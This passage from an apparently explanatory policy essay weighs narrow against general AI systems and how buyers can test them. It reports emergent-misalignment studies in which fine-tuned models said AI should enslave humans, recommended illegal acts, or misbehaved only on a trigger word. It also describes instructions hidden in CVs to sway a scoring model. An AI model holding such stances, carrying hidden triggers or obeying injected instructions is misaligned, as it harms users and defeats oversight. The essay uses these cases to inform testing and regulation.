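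They then tried to specialise a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, in the programming language Python. Pruning the model and retraining it on Python files used data much more efficiently than training a new model of similar size, either from scratch or by imitating a larger model. A developer who already has access to a general model may therefore find it cheaper to shrink that model than to train a new one.

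However, after some retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. The Python skill was apparently not confined to a recognisable set of neurons. The researchers also tested the pruned language models only on Python, so they did not show that the smaller models had lost their other abilities. A model that still writes good Python after pruning might also still write a convincing scam email. Michaud and colleagues accept this limitation, and add that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better.

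Another approach is to separate the skills during training. Cloud and colleagues do this with gradient routing, which Michaud and colleagues discuss as closely related work. The method directs different kinds of knowledge into different parts of a network, so developers can later remove a part and the knowledge in it. Before training, developers must decide what they may want to remove, so the method is of little use to a vendor that rents a finished model.

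### Narrow training with broad effects

Vendors more often specialise a general model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one task. This can make the model better at that task without making it narrower, and it sometimes changes how the model behaves everywhere else.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. After training, the model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans and recommended illegal acts. The original model gave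 no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Several comparisons helped them narrow down the cause:

- Training on secure code did not produce it.
- Training on the same insecure code did not produce it if the user had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class.
- Training on number sequences with unpleasant associations, such as 666, did produce it, so the effect is not specific to code.

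They suggest that the model learns the apparent intention behind the examples as well as the task. Someone who supplies dangerous code seems malicious if they do it secretly, but not if they do it for a lesson.

Other researchers have found the effect with bad medical advice and in several families of models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity as it answered to make it more honest. Two versions of this adjustment reduced the rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

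Betley and colleagues also found that a system can look narrow when it isn't. They fine-tuned a model that had not yet learned to hold a conversation, and it answered every question with code. When they put their questions inside a request to write a web application, the harmful content appeared in the code. One program displayed the message "join my cult".

The models trained on secure code behaved normally, and most of the harmful training sets were at least partly artificial, so these results don't show that fine-tuning usually makes a model dangerous. The vendor of a claims tool should worry most if its training examples show staff misleading customers or rejecting valid claims without a reason. If the tool can only return a score, customers will never see a hostile sentence, but the scores could still be affected.

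### Why tools turn into agents

Even if developers can build a narrow system, they may not want to keep it narrow. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will outperform systems that only advise. The pressure to let systems act comes from the people who build and buy them.

Branwen quotes the opposing view that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, scoring the possibilities and displaying the best ones without having aims of its own. He replies that people usually want the result rather than the advice. A map shows the route, but a self-driving car also takes the passenger there. He adds that an agent can become better informed than a tool because it can choose what to look up, which experiment to try next and how long to keep thinking.

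Commercial demand also makes it harder to keep AI systems narrow. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it. A hiring product could become more agentic through a series of reasonable requests. Employers might ask the vendor to let the ranking tool email rejected applicants, then arrange interviews, and later search the web for people who have not applied. After that last change, the product would choose where to look and whom to contact.

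*Tools want to become agents* argues that when a user asks an AI for the best plan, that plan may be to give the AI more to do, because the AI is one of the available resources. This argument applies to a system that can plan almost anything, but not to a rent-pricing tool, which can only return a price.

Some researchers doubt that agents will generally displace tools. They expect most of a model's ability to keep coming from training on fixed data, with agents as one of several ways to use it. For a task like scoring a CV, where all the information needed is in the file, an agent may offer little advantage. Branwen's argument is stronger for work that involves finding information, dealing with exceptions and following up, which narrow systems also tend to leave to people.

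### What developers connect to agents

The best available data on this trend comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of the tools that developers publish for AI agents. A tool is a function that an agent can call, for example to search a database or send an email. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers, small programs that offer one or more tools to agents. The servers all use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

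Stein distinguished tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, from tools that only read or analyse data. Stein also distinguished narrow-purpose tools, which give access to one constrained environment, from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser.

| Share of downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools that change something** | 27% | 65% |
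| **The same, for tools from registered companies** | 21% | 71% |
| **General-purpose tools** | 41% | 50% |

The move towards action is large, but the one towards generality is smaller and less certain. Human experts agreed with the study's automated labels 81% of the time on whether a tool acts, reads or analyses, but only 72% of the time on whether it is general-purpose. General-purpose servers became more popular, but their share of all published servers stayed at about 21% throughout the period.

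Downloads of narrow tools also grew very quickly. Total downloads rose from about 0.08 million in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If half of the February 2026 downloads were for narrow tools, downloads of those tools grew at least 80-fold.

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download does not prove that anyone used the tool. Developers trying things out probably account for many of the downloads, since about 90% were for software and IT work. The study covers only tools for agents, so it cannot show how many firms have replaced a narrow system with an agent.

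Stein's findings still matter for regulators, because a narrow tool is easier to control. The use and risk of a tool that transfers cryptocurrency are obvious, so a company can block it or require a person to approve each payment. But a browser tool can download a necessary file or malware, and a company can't tell from the tool's name which it will do next. Stein suggests that regulators and developers could require a person to authenticate consequential actions, such as large transfers, whichever tool the agent uses.

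### What a preference for narrow systems would cost

Narrow systems can be expensive to build. They need labelled data, specialist engineers and a separate round of testing for each task, whereas a new use for a general model may need only a new prompt. Suppose a purpose-built tool costs £100,000 and is used for five years. If it handles 500,000 claims a year, it costs 4p per claim. If it sorts 200 unusual letters a year, it costs £100 per letter, and a member of staff could read each one for far less. A firm that wanted a purpose-built tool for each of 300 tasks would spend £30 million.

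Relins and Birks see this expense as partly useful because it keeps the number of systems low enough for auditors and regulators to examine. But high costs also favour large vendors and can leave small public bodies without any system. A council that can't afford a narrow tool might continue with a slow manual process that also produces many errors.

Preferring narrow systems could also mean worse results. If a general model finds 95% of fraudulent claims and a narrow one finds 90%, the insurer misses twice as many with the narrow model. Aguirre thinks society would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI, and points out that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, used about 1/100,000 of the computing that went into GPT-4. He accepts that some medical advances would take longer, and considers this a real loss. He also suggests a compromise in which developers use half of a model's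 computing for general training and half for training on a narrower range of tasks. That might preserve much of the performance, but the model would not be narrow in Relins and Birks's sense.

The record of narrow systems is a more serious objection. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow AI in criminal justice has often gone wrong, and cite research on uneven accuracy in facial analysis, weak predictions of reoffending and predictive policing based on bad data. They reply that researchers could find these faults because the tasks were well defined. This is a good reason to think narrow systems are easier to investigate, but it does not mean that anyone will investigate them or act on the results. For example, officials knew about the flaw in Robodebt and kept the scheme going for years.

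Some narrow systems are dangerous because they work well. Biological design tools, for example, propose new proteins or changes to existing organisms. A tool that suggests changes to help a harmless virus carry a gene therapy past a patient's immune system might also be misused to make a dangerous virus harder to fight. The tool could pose this risk without any autonomy or any knowledge of unrelated subjects such as history or law.

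Aguirre makes an exception for such cases and would place an expert virology system in a higher regulatory tier even if it was narrow and passive. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, took a similar approach. It set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a thousandth of the computing it specified for other models. A safe harbour for narrow systems would need a similar exception, or it would protect some of the tools that most need supervision.

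These objections weaken the case for a general preference for narrow systems, but they still allow a more limited one. Technological parsimony makes most sense for decisions that are frequent, important to the people affected and easy to score against a known answer, such as whether a benefit claim meets a set of conditions. A public body could still choose a general model for such a decision, but it would have to explain why in writing and show that the model did better in a test. The narrow tool should have to pass the same test, because being easier to check is little reason to prefer it unless someone does the checking.

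### How to check that a system is narrow

A sales demonstration is a poor test of narrowness because the vendor chooses the requests. A buyer should start by asking which model performs each step, including any step a supplier handles, because products that all rank CVs can differ a great deal.

| | Small model trained on CVs | General model behind a form | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
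| **What it can return** | A score | A score, if other software blocks everything else | Text, emails or changes to files |
| **An instruction hidden in a CV** | It cannot follow the instruction | It may change the score | It may change the score or take an action |
| **Access it needs** | The applications | The applications | Possibly email, calendars and the web |
| **What to test after an update** | Accuracy and bias | Accuracy, bias and hidden instructions | All of these, and every permission |

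Permissions are the easiest part to verify. A product that only scores applications needs to read them and store a number, so the buyer's IT staff can withhold access to email, payments and the web. The restriction then holds even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Staff should also keep a list of every tool the product can call and who may add one.

The buyer can then send requests that the product ought to refuse or ignore, such as a CV with a hidden instruction or a question about tax. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a useful approximation:

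highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

A product that passes 300 tests could therefore still fail about 1% of the time. If it received 10,000 such requests a year, it might follow as many as 100 of them. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the buyer would need about 3,000 tests with no failures. This is close to the kind of guarantee Aguirre asks for, but it holds only for requests like those tested, and a determined attacker will look for one that the testers did not try.

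If the vendor has fine-tuned a general model, some of the tests should look for emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when questions were formatted like the training examples, so testers should ask unrelated questions in the format the product normally receives. These tests can still miss a problem, because the researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when the request contained a trigger, such as a particular word.

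A vendor may claim that it has completely removed a model's other abilities. Testing that claim properly requires access to the model's weights, which a regulator is more likely to get than a customer is. The regulator could briefly retrain the model on a supposedly missing skill. If the model learns the skill much faster than a new model could, the vendor has hidden the ability without removing it.

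These results apply only to the version of the product that was tested. Relins and Birks want regulators to be able to require new tests when a model changes and to suspend approval if the old evidence no longer holds. A buyer could put the same condition in its contract, so that a product loses its "narrow" label whenever the vendor replaces the model or gives it a new tool, until it passes the tests again.
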